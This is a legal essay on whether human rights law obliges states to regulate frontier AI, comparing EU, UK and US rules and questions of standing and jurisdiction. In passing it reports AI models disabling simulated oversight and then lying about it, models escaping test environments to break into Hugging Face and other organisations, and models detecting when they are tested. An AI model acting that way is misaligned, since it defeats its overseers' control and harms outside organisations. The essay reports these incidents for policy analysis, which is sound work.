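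The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control that would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse. It also described early signs of those abilities. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The length of the tasks that AI agents could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When the report came out, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), "There were a number of concerns that were only theoretical until this year."

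The Hugging Face breach five months later made the danger easier to ascertain, because it happened outside a simulation, but it did not make a permanent loss of control imminent. The argument from the Swiss climate case, that a danger is close if the last chance to prevent it is close, would be harder to make for AI. The climate panel could estimate how much more carbon dioxide would warm the world past a given temperature, but nobody can yet say which AI model would be the last that people could control.

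The Human Rights Committee does not require a threat to be imminent, so the parties would instead argue over whether it was "reasonably" foreseeable. The government would point to the experts who consider the whole scenario implausible. If that failed, the government would cite *Billy* and say that it still had time to intervene. The complainant's best answer would be to name something the government could do now. The risk depends partly on what people allow AI systems to do, and a state can already decide whether companies may connect them to a power grid or let them run code there without human approval.

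## Whether existing AI rules would satisfy the duty

If a court accepted that developing frontier AI is a dangerous activity and that the threat to life was real and near enough, it would compare the government's laws and supervision with the requirements in *Öneryıldız*. The European Union's rules, as written, meet many of these requirements. Britain has relied mainly on companies' cooperation, and the United States on voluntary federal commitments and the laws of a few states.

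### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The EU has not joined the European Convention, so a complaint would be against a member state, which would cite the Act as part of its own law.

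Article 55 of the Act requires developers to test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack. These risks include chemical and biological incidents, hacking and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A member state could therefore argue that its law expressly covers catastrophic AI risk.

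Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, although they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

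The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can demand information and access to a model and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to begin with technical talks and uses these powers when talks are not enough.

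Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. The office had reason to ask, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office found insufficient. One of the office's questions is whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

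The Act does not require a licence to train or release a model. A developer only has to notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The lack of a licence requirement may not matter much, because states can choose how to meet the duty, and notification combined with a power to stop a release achieves much of what a licence would.

A more serious gap is the exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the coverage of the two incidents say it puts testing outside the Act, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. The *Öneryıldız* list covers both setting up and operating a dangerous activity. A law on explosives that applied only once they left the factory would not protect the people living near it. The Commission evidently takes a wider view of its powers, since it is asking about test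 environments. The exemption would also be less help to a company testing a model it already sells.

The AI Office is also small. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when the new powers took effect. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for staff working on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A court is unlikely to find a violation from staff numbers alone, but a shortage of inspectors would become important evidence if a danger went unnoticed. In the Paraguayan pesticide case, the environment ministry had admitted to such a shortage.

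### The United Kingdom

At the end of 2025, Britain had no statute written for frontier AI. The government had said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill.

Britain had the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. The institute gave Britain more technical expertise than most governments had, but companies took part in its testing voluntarily. No law obliged them to submit a model, wait for the results or fix what the institute found, and the institute could not block a release.

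Several general statutes also apply to AI companies:

- The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to avoid exposing the public to risks to health and safety, so far as is reasonably practicable.
- The Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes hacking, with life imprisonment in the gravest cases.
- The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 allows prosecutors to charge a company whose gross management failures cause a death.
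- The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when a serious threat to human welfare has arisen or is about to.

None of these statutes tells a developer which tests to run, how to contain a model during them or what to report.

### The United States

The United States is bound by the Covenant but not the European Convention, so the relevant standard is General Comment 36. Under the comment, states should adopt "appropriate laws or other measures" against foreseeable threats to life and continuously supervise private entities.

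The main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. They promise internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

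In December the White House published dates for these promises. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the auditor pledge on 31 December by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

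The government could argue that the Accord is one of the "other measures" the general comment allows. That argument is weaker on supervision, which the comment expects the state to provide. An auditor hired by the company is no substitute unless officials can see the findings and act on them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation. Doing so would answer much of this criticism.

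Some US states have passed binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell state officials about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

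Because the Covenant binds every level of government, the federal government could cite these laws in its defence. Five of the Accord's six signatories have their headquarters in California, so that state's law also has effects beyond its borders. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the federal government tried to strike down the only binding rules, it could hardly cite them as proof that it was protecting life.

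### The rules against the checklist

The table applies the *Öneryıldız* requirements to the three systems. For an AI developer, "setting up" means starting to train a model, and "operation" means testing, using and releasing it.

| Requirement | European Union (December 2026) | United Kingdom (end of 2025) | United States (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | None, but developers must notify the Commission | None | None |
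| Setting up | Notification, with no approval needed to start training | No AI-specific rules | No federal approval needed |
| Operation | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, with an exemption for work before release | General health and safety law | Voluntary controls under the Accord; California developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Security | Compulsory protection of the model and its hardware | No rules specific to frontier models | California frameworks must cover security |
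| Supervision | AI Office can demand information and access | AI Security Institute tests by agreement | Auditors hired by the companies; some reporting to California |
| Compulsory safety measures | Yes, largely designed by the developer | None specific to frontier models | None under the Accord; some in California |
| Public information | Compulsory summary of training content, but no general right to see safety tests | Institute publishes some findings | Safety frameworks and release reports in California |
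| Fault detection | Model testing, incident reports and a whistleblower channel | Voluntary testing | Audits still to come; incident reports in California |
| Enforcement in practice | Formal requests for information since August 2026 | No frontier AI rules to enforce | Accord has no penalties; California sued OpenAI in November 2026 |
| Accountability after harm | Fines on companies; member states' criminal law | General criminal law and inquests | State criminal law and civil lawsuits |

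None of the three systems in the table requires a licence to develop frontier AI. If a licence were essential, all three would fail the duty, but the European Court has accepted that states may protect life by other means. The systems' differences in supervision and compulsory measures are more important. A European official can order a developer to reduce a risk, under a law written for that purpose, while the British institute could only recommend it.

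Even the EU's rules leave developers to decide most of what safety requires. The Act requires them to reduce systemic risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. An inspector could quickly check compliance with the Turkish rules on rubbish tips, whereas the AI Office has to judge whether a company's reasoning about its risks is good enough. This difference is due more to the limits of current science than to a lack of ambition among lawmakers, and a court would probably accept it for now.

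### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, opened for signature a separate treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. According to the Council of Europe handbook, the treaty requires states to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, both beforehand and throughout an AI system's life. It also calls for concrete and objective criteria for assessing those risks.

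The treaty does not require licences, outside tests or incident reports. States can apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with private AI in some other way. Like the AI Act, it exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, but the treaty's exemption does not apply where testing could interfere with human rights. The treaty could therefore cover a test in which a model might escape and break into other organisations' computers, which makes it stronger than the AI Act on this point.

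The EU, Britain and the United States all signed the treaty on the day it opened, but none had ratified it by late 2025. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. Until a state ratifies a treaty it has signed, its only obligation under the treaty is to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

A complainant could still cite the treaty in Strasbourg, because the Court in *Öneryıldız* gave weight to treaties that most European states had not yet joined. The treaty would support a duty to assess the risks of frontier AI, but not a duty to adopt any particular safeguard.

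### The government's defence

A government with few AI rules would first invoke the wide margin of appreciation that states have in difficult technical fields. It could argue that a statute written today might require the wrong tests within a year, while a skilled public institute can change its methods as models change. This argument is respectable if the government, unlike the Russian authorities at Tyrnauz, actually made a choice and can show why voluntary testing seemed better than licensing.

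The British government's most useful precedent would be paragraph 112 of *Brincat*, where the European Court of Human Rights left open the possibility that a state could meet the duty in practice without a dedicated law. The government could argue that its institute provides this practical protection.

A government that relied on voluntary testing would have to prove that it protected people in practice, by showing that developers submitted their most capable models in time, that the institute could examine them properly, and that companies corrected the dangers it found. Voluntary testing might pass if every company cooperated, but it would fail when a company refused, which is when people most need protection. The passage in *Brincat* leaves open the possibility that such an arrangement could satisfy the duty, but it does not describe one that did, and Malta lost the case.

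The government would also cite its existing criminal and product-safety law. The Court expects a state's legal framework to deter threats to life, particularly through criminal law, and a general duty such as the one in the Health and Safety at Work Act can cover dangers that nobody had in mind when Parliament passed it. A complainant could respond that the European Commission's *AI Act* describes existing law as "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI, but this is only modest support because the Commission's examples are unfair hiring and benefit decisions, not mass death.

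A better objection is that these laws mostly operate after harm has occurred. The threat of prosecution may deter a manager from ignoring a known fault, but it does not help a manager who does not know the fault exists. Under *Öneryıldız*, states must have procedures that find faults before anyone dies. A general safety statute could support such procedures only if an inspectorate had the staff to apply it to AI and told developers what it expected.

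The last part of the defence is that most frontier developers are foreign. A small European country cannot inspect a laboratory in California, and the extent of its duty depends partly on how far it can reduce the danger. But a state can set conditions for access to its market. According to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the EU's powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

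Those conditions would not stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model and using it only in its own country. The defence is therefore sound when models are developed abroad but weak when they are sold domestically. It is weakest for a state that hosts a leading developer, as Britain hosts Google DeepMind.

### Candidates for the gas vents

A complainant would want to name a specific safety measure that the government had failed to take, as the Istanbul authorities had failed to install a gas-extraction system. The best candidates are incident reporting, outside testing, security requirements and a power to stop a deployment.

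**Incident reporting** would be the easiest measure to defend as affordable. The EU and California already require it, and a company that has already investigated a failure for itself can send the findings to a regulator at little cost. But a report does not make a model safer by itself. It is more like the observation posts at Tyrnauz than the gas pipes, because it gives people time to act if they are ready to.

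In Europe, much depends on what a company must report. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. OpenAI also informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but might not in future ones. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

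**Outside testing** is also common enough to count as a recognised precaution. Britain set up an institute for it, and six American companies have promised to hire auditors. But auditing a company's controls is different from testing its models. An auditor might confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without knowing whether the tests could reveal a dangerous ability. Even a good test can miss such an ability if the model detects that it is being tested. A government could reasonably choose between kinds of test, but it would struggle to justify having no independent check.

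**Security requirements** are the most similar to the gas vents because they act on the danger itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet from a supposedly secure test environment. A rule requiring companies to test models' hacking ability only on systems with no connection to outside networks would address that route directly. Engineers have isolated sensitive computers this way for decades. The rule would not help with a model that needs internet access to do its work. Security would also cost far more if the state required protection against theft by foreign intelligence services. A complainant should therefore ask for the cheaper measure, basic containment during dangerous tests.

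**A power to stop a deployment** imposes almost no burden until a government uses it. After the summer's incidents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). British ministers might be able to use emergency regulations, but only once an emergency had begun or was about to begin. Anthropic restricted two models at the US government's request. If a company refused such a request, a government without a legal power to stop the deployment might lose days or weeks looking for one.

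This power is limited when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can copy them, so a recall would come too late. A state would need to act before release, which requires advance notice and some way to examine the model.

For that reason, a complainant would do better to ask for a small set of connected measures than for a single one. A developer would notify the state of its most capable models, let independent specialists test them, contain them during dangerous tests and report serious failures. The state could then delay a release while a serious danger remained. Each measure already exists somewhere in law or company practice, so the Court would not have to invent any of them.

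The government could still dispute how well these measures would work. Nobody can show that they would prevent a loss of control, although it is easier to explain how they would help against misuse. The complainant would answer that Öneryıldız did not have to prove that gas drains would have saved his family either.

### No rules, weak rules and unenforced rules

A breach of the duty is easiest to prove when a state has not enforced its own rules. In the cases about the Istanbul rubbish tip, the Vladivostok reservoir and the Paraguayan pesticides, the rule showed that the state considered the precaution reasonable, so the complainants only had to show that officials had not applied it.

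A government with no rules at all cannot rely on its freedom to choose between measures if it never chose any. But the complainant must first persuade the court that the activity needed special rules, and there is no clear precedent for finding a violation based on missing rules alone. The government can also cite *Brincat* to argue that practical measures were enough.

Weak rules are the hardest for a court to condemn, because it would have to fault a decision that the legislature actually made. Its best ground for doing so would be that the rules don't cover a known danger. The AI Act's exemption for testing before release might provide that ground, now that a test has led to a real break-in. A complaint that the Act should have required safer models in general would probably fail.

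This order means that a government that passes a demanding law and neglects it may be easier to sue than one that passes no law, which seems to reward inaction. The Court can reduce that incentive by using other states' laws and ordinary industry practice as a benchmark. The more countries require incident reports and outside tests, the harder it is for the rest to argue that these are unreasonable burdens.

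The EU's AI Office used its powers within three weeks of receiving them, asking leading developers about security, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In December 2026 it would therefore be too early to call the EU's rules for frontier AI unenforced. The Office's handling of the summer's incidents will be better evidence of whether the rules are enforced. If it found serious failures and kept holding talks for years, a member state defending the AI Act in Strasbourg would have the same difficulty as Italy had over its slow response to the Campania waste.

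If the British government still relied on voluntary tests, it would have almost no specific rules, and its main defence would be *Brincat*. Under the Covenant, the United States would be in a similar position at federal level, though California's rules would help its defence somewhat. Neither government would necessarily lose, since the complainant would still have to prove that the danger was sufficiently real.

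### Investigating AI incidents and near misses

If an AI agent shut down a hospital's ventilators, the government would have a duty to investigate even if nurses restarted them before anyone died. The patients would be in much the same position as the residents who escaped the flood at Vladivostok. The break-in at Hugging Face would not trigger this duty, because it put nobody's life in danger.

That leaves out most of the incidents a regulator could learn from before a catastrophe. A model that escapes from a test environment and steals data has physically harmed nobody, but the same weakness might matter a great deal in a more capable model. A complainant should base the demand to investigate such cases on the framework duty, which requires procedures for finding faults and mistakes. That duty applies before anyone is hurt and does not require a criminal inquiry.

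European law covers these near misses only partly. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's definition also mostly requires death or injury, but it includes one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This fits the *Öneryıldız* requirement better because it makes companies report a warning sign.

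The EU also has a way to study incidents that fall below the reporting threshold. The European Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. At such a meeting, the experts can identify a common weakness, but they still depend on companies or regulators for the evidence.

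If an AI system killed people, an administrative fine would probably not satisfy the investigative duty where the negligence was grave. The AI Office can fine a company but cannot prosecute anyone, so national prosecutors would have to take over. They would need the model's activity logs, the test results and the messages in which employees discussed the risk, much of which would probably be stored in the United States. In *Güzelyurtlu and Others v. Cyprus and Turkey* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life can require states to cooperate when evidence or suspects are in another country. A European state would have to properly request American help, but the Convention could not oblige the United States to give it. A rule requiring developers to preserve logs and make them available to regulators as a condition of selling in Europe would make European states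 less dependent on that help.

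## Who can complain, and against which state

A government with poor AI rules can lose a human rights case only if an eligible person complains to a body that has power over that government. Three invented complainants, who all fear that a frontier model will cause mass deaths, show how much depends on this:

- a Londoner, who complains against the United Kingdom about a developer based in London;
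- a Lisbon resident, who complains against the United Kingdom about the same developer;
- a Berliner, who complains against the United States about a developer in California.

The three cities have very different legal positions, though they may face the same danger, because an engineered virus or an AI model beyond human control could reach all of them.

### Which states accept complaints

The European Convention binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, all of which must answer individual complaints at the European Court of Human Rights. The Covenant has far more parties, but a state can join it and still refuse individual complaints by not joining its Optional Protocol.

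| State | European Convention | Covenant | Individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Party | Party | Not accepted |
| Portugal | Party | Party | Accepted |
| Germany | Party | Party | Accepted |
| France | Party | Party | Accepted |
| United States | Not a party | Party | Not accepted |
| China | Not a party | Signed in 1998, never ratified | Not accepted |

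Individuals therefore cannot complain to either body about the two countries with most of the leading developers. The Londoner can complain only to the European Court, and so has to show a real and imminent risk to life. The Committee's threshold, a reasonably foreseeable threat, is easier to meet and formally binds Britain, but no individual can ask the Committee to apply it to Britain.

The Berliner has only weak options against the United States. American courts will not enforce the Covenant directly, because the United States declared on ratifying it that the main articles were not self-executing, meaning they need further legislation to take effect in court. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights accepts petitions against the United States under a 1948 declaration, but the US government regards its recommendations as non-binding. In 2006 the Commission declined to process a petition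 alleging that American emissions harmed Inuit people in the Arctic. Germany could complain to the Human Rights Committee, since both countries accept complaints from other states, but governments very rarely use such procedures. Campaigners can also send evidence to the Committee for its periodic review of the United States, which ends in recommendations.

None of these routes leads to an enforceable judgment. The Berliner would probably do better to complain against Germany for failing to protect people in Germany from American AI models.

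### A danger that crosses a border

States owe Convention rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction". The Londoner meets that condition by living in Britain, but the Lisbon resident does not. The main obstacle to the Lisbon resident's complaint is *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, which the European Court of Human Rights (2024) decided on the same day as the Swiss climate case.

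Six young people living in Portugal had complained against their own country and 32 others, including Britain, over climate change. They argued that each state controlled the emissions on its territory and could foresee the harm abroad, and so had control over their "Convention interests". The Court agreed that states have ultimate control over the activities that produce emissions, that those emissions contribute to harm in other countries, and that climate change is "of a truly existential nature for humankind". But it unanimously refused to extend jurisdiction.

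The judges held that to have jurisdiction over people abroad, a state must control the people themselves, not merely their interests. A government does not acquire jurisdiction just because its decisions affect them, or because it could make a decision that would help them. Otherwise almost anyone in the world could bring a claim against any member state over its emissions, and states could not foresee to whom they owed duties. A Verfassungsblog commentary called the outcome dismaying at first glance but predictable from the earlier case law.

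The existing exceptions mainly cover territory that a state controls abroad, usually through its army, and people whom its agents detain, beat or shoot. They are of little use to the Lisbon resident, because Britain does not control Lisbon and a company's AI model is not a state agent.

An exception may arise after a disaster if a state opens its own criminal investigation into deaths abroad. According to the European Court of Human Rights, doing so may create a jurisdictional link between that state and the victims' relatives. If British prosecutors investigated a London developer over deaths in Lisbon, the families there might be able to complain that the investigation was inadequate, but they could not complain that Britain had failed to prevent the deaths.

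The Lisbon resident has one argument that the young climate applicants lacked, because frontier AI comes from a small number of known companies. Emissions, the Court noted, come from basic activities such as transport, housing and farming, and generally cannot be traced to particular dangerous installations. In 2025 the Court rejected two more climate complaints, *Uricchio* and *De Conto*, which residents of Italy had brought against more than thirty states each, and remarked that the applicants had made no specific arguments about jurisdiction abroad. Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) suggests that this remark could be an invitation to argue the point properly, but adds that a future climate case would need a convincing new line of argument.

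The Lisbon resident would probably lose, because pointing to a few identifiable companies answers only part of the Court's objection. Even with so few sources of danger, there would be no limit on the number of people who might suffer from it. If the claim succeeded, Britain would owe nearly everyone on Earth a duty to regulate its AI companies, a result the Court refused to accept for emissions.

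The Court said its approach left no gap in protection, because each state remains answerable for its own share of the problem. That reasoning is fairly persuasive for climate change, since every state produces emissions and can cut them, but less so for AI. People in Lisbon can hold Portugal to account, but Portugal has no leading AI developer to regulate, so they would have to rely on people in Britain to challenge the British rules.

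### Wider tests of jurisdiction

The Human Rights Committee would be more receptive to the Lisbon resident's argument. Paragraph 63 of General Comment 36 says that a state has jurisdiction over everyone "over whose enjoyment of the right to life it exercises power or effective control". This is close to the test the European Court rejected, which was based on control over a person's interests. The paragraph includes people abroad if the state's military or other activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner".

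Paragraph 22 applies the same idea to private business. If activities on a state's territory have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people elsewhere, the state must take legislative and other measures to ensure that those activities are consistent with the right to life. The paragraph expressly mentions companies based in the state's territory, so it would cover an AI developer based there.

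The word "direct" could still cause difficulty. If a model running on the company's own servers broke into a Portuguese hospital's computers, the effect would be fairly direct. If a terrorist in a third country used the model to help make a virus, a government would say that the terrorist's decision broke the causal link. The complainant could answer that the rule is meant to address foreseeable harm, and that developers themselves test for misuse.

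The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to cross-border harm in its 2017 opinion on the environment. It held that people abroad come under the jurisdiction of the state where the harm originates if that state has effective control over the activity and the activity is causally linked to the harm to their rights. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied this test to carbon emissions in *Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021), but dismissed the children's complaints because they had not first gone to national courts.

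The applicants in *Duarte Agostinho* cited both precedents, but the European Court of Human Rights replied that they rested on a notion of jurisdiction its own case law had not recognised. It also said that treaties on cross-border damage distinguish between the activity, which falls within one state's jurisdiction, and its effects, which fall within another's.

So the bodies with the most helpful tests cannot hear the Lisbon resident's complaint against Britain. The same person could use paragraph 22 against France, which accepts complaints to the Human Rights Committee and is home to the AI developer Mistral. The test would also favour the Berliner against the United States, but the United States does not accept such complaints, and it has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both on its territory and subject to its jurisdiction.

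### A risk that everyone shares

The Londoner has no problem with jurisdiction but has to qualify as a victim. The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a complaint on behalf of the public by someone the law or policy has not personally affected.

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights said that people who fear a future violation can be victims only in highly exceptional circumstances. They need "reasonable and convincing evidence" that a violation affecting them personally is likely. The Court took this test partly from *Asselbourg and Others v. Luxembourg* (1999), in which residents complained about the permits for a steelworks. They lost because it was not enough to mention the pollution risks inherent in making steel from scrap. A Londoner who mentioned only the risks inherent in making powerful AI could lose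 for the same reason.

The Court has a looser rule for laws that affect a whole "class of people", such as an ethnic minority that a constitution bars from office. It declined to use that rule for climate change because the class would include virtually everybody. Instead, an applicant must both face a high intensity of exposure to its effects and have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

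The Court called this threshold "especially high", and the four older Swiss women did not reach it. They belonged to a group at particular risk from heatwaves, and three of them described how heat affected their medical conditions. But the judges thought that public measures in Switzerland, or reasonable precautions the women could take themselves, could relieve any worsening of their health.

According to Columbia Law School, no individual had met the test in any climate case by February 2026. The Court repeatedly cited missing or inadequate medical certificates. ECHR Blog (2025) concluded from one of these decisions, *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, that applicants need medical evidence of how severely a risk affects them, and that evidence of a general risk is not enough.

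On a literal reading, the Londoner might have a stronger case than the Swiss women. If the risk of a catastrophe were real, its severity would be beyond dispute. The second condition could also be easier to meet, because the Londoner could do little to adapt. People can draw the curtains and drink water in a heatwave, but there is no equivalent precaution against losing control of an advanced AI system.

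The weakness in this argument is that the Court chose the conditions to pick out a few people from a population in which everyone faced some risk, and a condition that all eight billion people meet can't do that. The Court would probably treat the Londoner's complaint as an *actio popularis*. The odd result would be that the more people a danger threatens, the harder it is for any one of them to complain about it.

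Someone with a particular medical weakness would be a better complainant. A Londoner whose immune system is suppressed after a transplant could show a doctor's letter explaining why an engineered virus would be unusually dangerous to them, and a patient on a home ventilator could do the same for an attack on the electricity supply. *Müllner v. Austria* may show how far this approach can go. The applicant has a form of multiple sclerosis that worsens in heat, and the Court gave the case priority. Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (June 2026) described it as potentially the next major test. A win for Mr Müllner would help the transplant patient but do little for a healthy Londoner.

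Victim status is easier to establish in pollution cases. Völkerrechtsblog's *New ECtHR Climate Cases* (2025) explains that when severe environmental damage affects a whole region, the Court accepts people as victims because they live there, as it did for residents of Campania in *Cannavacciuolo*. But people living near an AI developer's office are in no more danger from an engineered pandemic than people elsewhere, so there is no particular affected region by which to identify victims.

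### An association instead of a person

The European Court of Human Rights allowed the Swiss women's association to act for people affected by climate change, although its members' own complaints had failed. To do so, an association must be lawfully established in the country or have standing to act there, its purpose must include defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and it must be genuinely qualified and representative. It does not have to show that any of those people would qualify as victims. Sefkow-Werner's *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* describes these criteria as mostly formal, in contrast to the high threshold for individuals.

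Several of the Court's reasons would apply to catastrophic AI risk. Cases about it would be technical and expensive, the outcome would affect a great many people, and those with the most to lose might be children or people not yet born. The Londoner could therefore help found an association for people in Britain who want protection from dangerous AI.

However, the Court described climate change as a special case, and so far it has treated it as one. In *Cannavacciuolo* it refused to let associations act for residents. According to Strasbourg Observers (2025), it refused because the associations' members could apply in their own names, as some had, and because the case was "plainly not concerned with the issue of climate change". Opinio Juris' *Not a Leg to Stand On* (2025) criticises the result for unnecessarily dividing victims of climate change from victims of other environmental harm.

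An association complaining about AI would have a good answer to the first reason. Residents of Campania could complain themselves, so they did not need an association. If no healthy individual can complain about AI, refusing the association would leave nobody to bring the case. In the Swiss judgment, the Court worried that overly strict rules on who can complain could leave even obvious government failures without a remedy in Strasbourg.

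The second reason is harder to overcome. When the Court called climate change a common concern of humankind, it quoted a treaty that almost every state had joined, and Switzerland did not dispute the science. Governments have made no comparable commitment about losing control of AI. Judge Eicke objected that the majority had "unnecessarily expanded" the rules on victims even for climate change. A Chamber would probably leave any further expansion to the Grand Chamber.

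The association would also have to be careful about what it asked for. In *Fliegenschnee*, an Austrian environmental organisation wanted ministers to ban the sale of fossil fuels under the country's trade law. The Court accepted that the organisation was lawfully established and existed to protect the environment, but questioned whether it could defend its members' human rights (Peters 2026, *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*). It then rejected the complaint because the Convention requires an overall framework and does not entitle anyone to a particular measure. An AI association that demanded a ban on training frontier models would risk rejection for the same reason. It would have a better chance if it complained that Britain had no binding framework.

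### One state's share of the danger

Switzerland argued that it produced too small a share of the world's emissions for its actions to make much difference. The European Court of Human Rights called this the "drop in the ocean" argument and rejected it.

To link the harm to the state's failure, it is enough for applicants to show that the authorities did not take a reasonable step that had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. They do not have to prove that the harm would not have happened "but for" the failure. Each state is responsible for its own conduct, according to its own capabilities, and cannot escape that responsibility by pointing to other states.

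The British government would similarly argue that if it restricted the London developer, a company in California or China might build an equally dangerous model a few months later. The Londoner could reply that the test is what Britain could have done about the model that caused the harm. Independent testing before release might have revealed that the model could help someone make a virus, and the model could not have helped anyone do so if it had never been released. The government's argument would be stronger if an equivalent model were already available elsewhere, because stopping the British one would then have little prospect of changing the outcome.

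The comparison with climate change is weaker for a state with no leading AI developer, such as Portugal. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to global warming, so a small country that cuts its emissions always reduces the total. AI risk does not necessarily accumulate in this way, because a single laboratory abroad might cause a catastrophe regardless of anything Portugal had done. A Portuguese law on training frontier models would have almost no prospect of preventing it, since nobody trains them there.

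But the test also covers measures that mitigate harm. Portugal could prepare its hospitals to work through a cyberattack, require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and improve its system for detecting outbreaks. Its regulators could ask the European Commission to use its powers over a foreign model on sale in the EU. Each step could have a real prospect of saving lives in Portugal. The Lisbon resident's claim against Portugal would therefore be mainly about preparation and access to the market, as would the Berliner's claim against Germany.

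The Court also relied on the UN climate treaty, in which states agreed that each should act according to its responsibilities and capabilities. No AI treaty divides the work this way, so judges would find it harder to decide Portugal's fair share.

### National courts first

Applicants must use effective national remedies before going to the European Court of Human Rights. The young people in *Duarte Agostinho* went there directly, which is why they lost even against Portugal. They wanted the Court to rule first so that national courts could follow it. The Court said that national courts should rule first, and that applicants must try a remedy even if they doubt it will succeed, unless it is obviously futile.

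Portuguese law gives the Lisbon resident an unusual advantage because it allows anyone to bring a popular action to protect public health, the environment or quality of life, without showing a direct interest. The resident could therefore bring in Portugal the kind of public claim that the Strasbourg court refuses to hear. Public health would be a natural basis for a case about an engineered virus, but a less obvious one for a case about losing control of AI.

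British law would help the Londoner less. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets victims challenge public authorities for violating Convention rights, but it expressly excludes a failure to put a bill before Parliament, so a claim that ministers should have introduced an AI bill would fail. The Londoner could still challenge a regulator's failure to use powers it already has, for instance under health and safety law.

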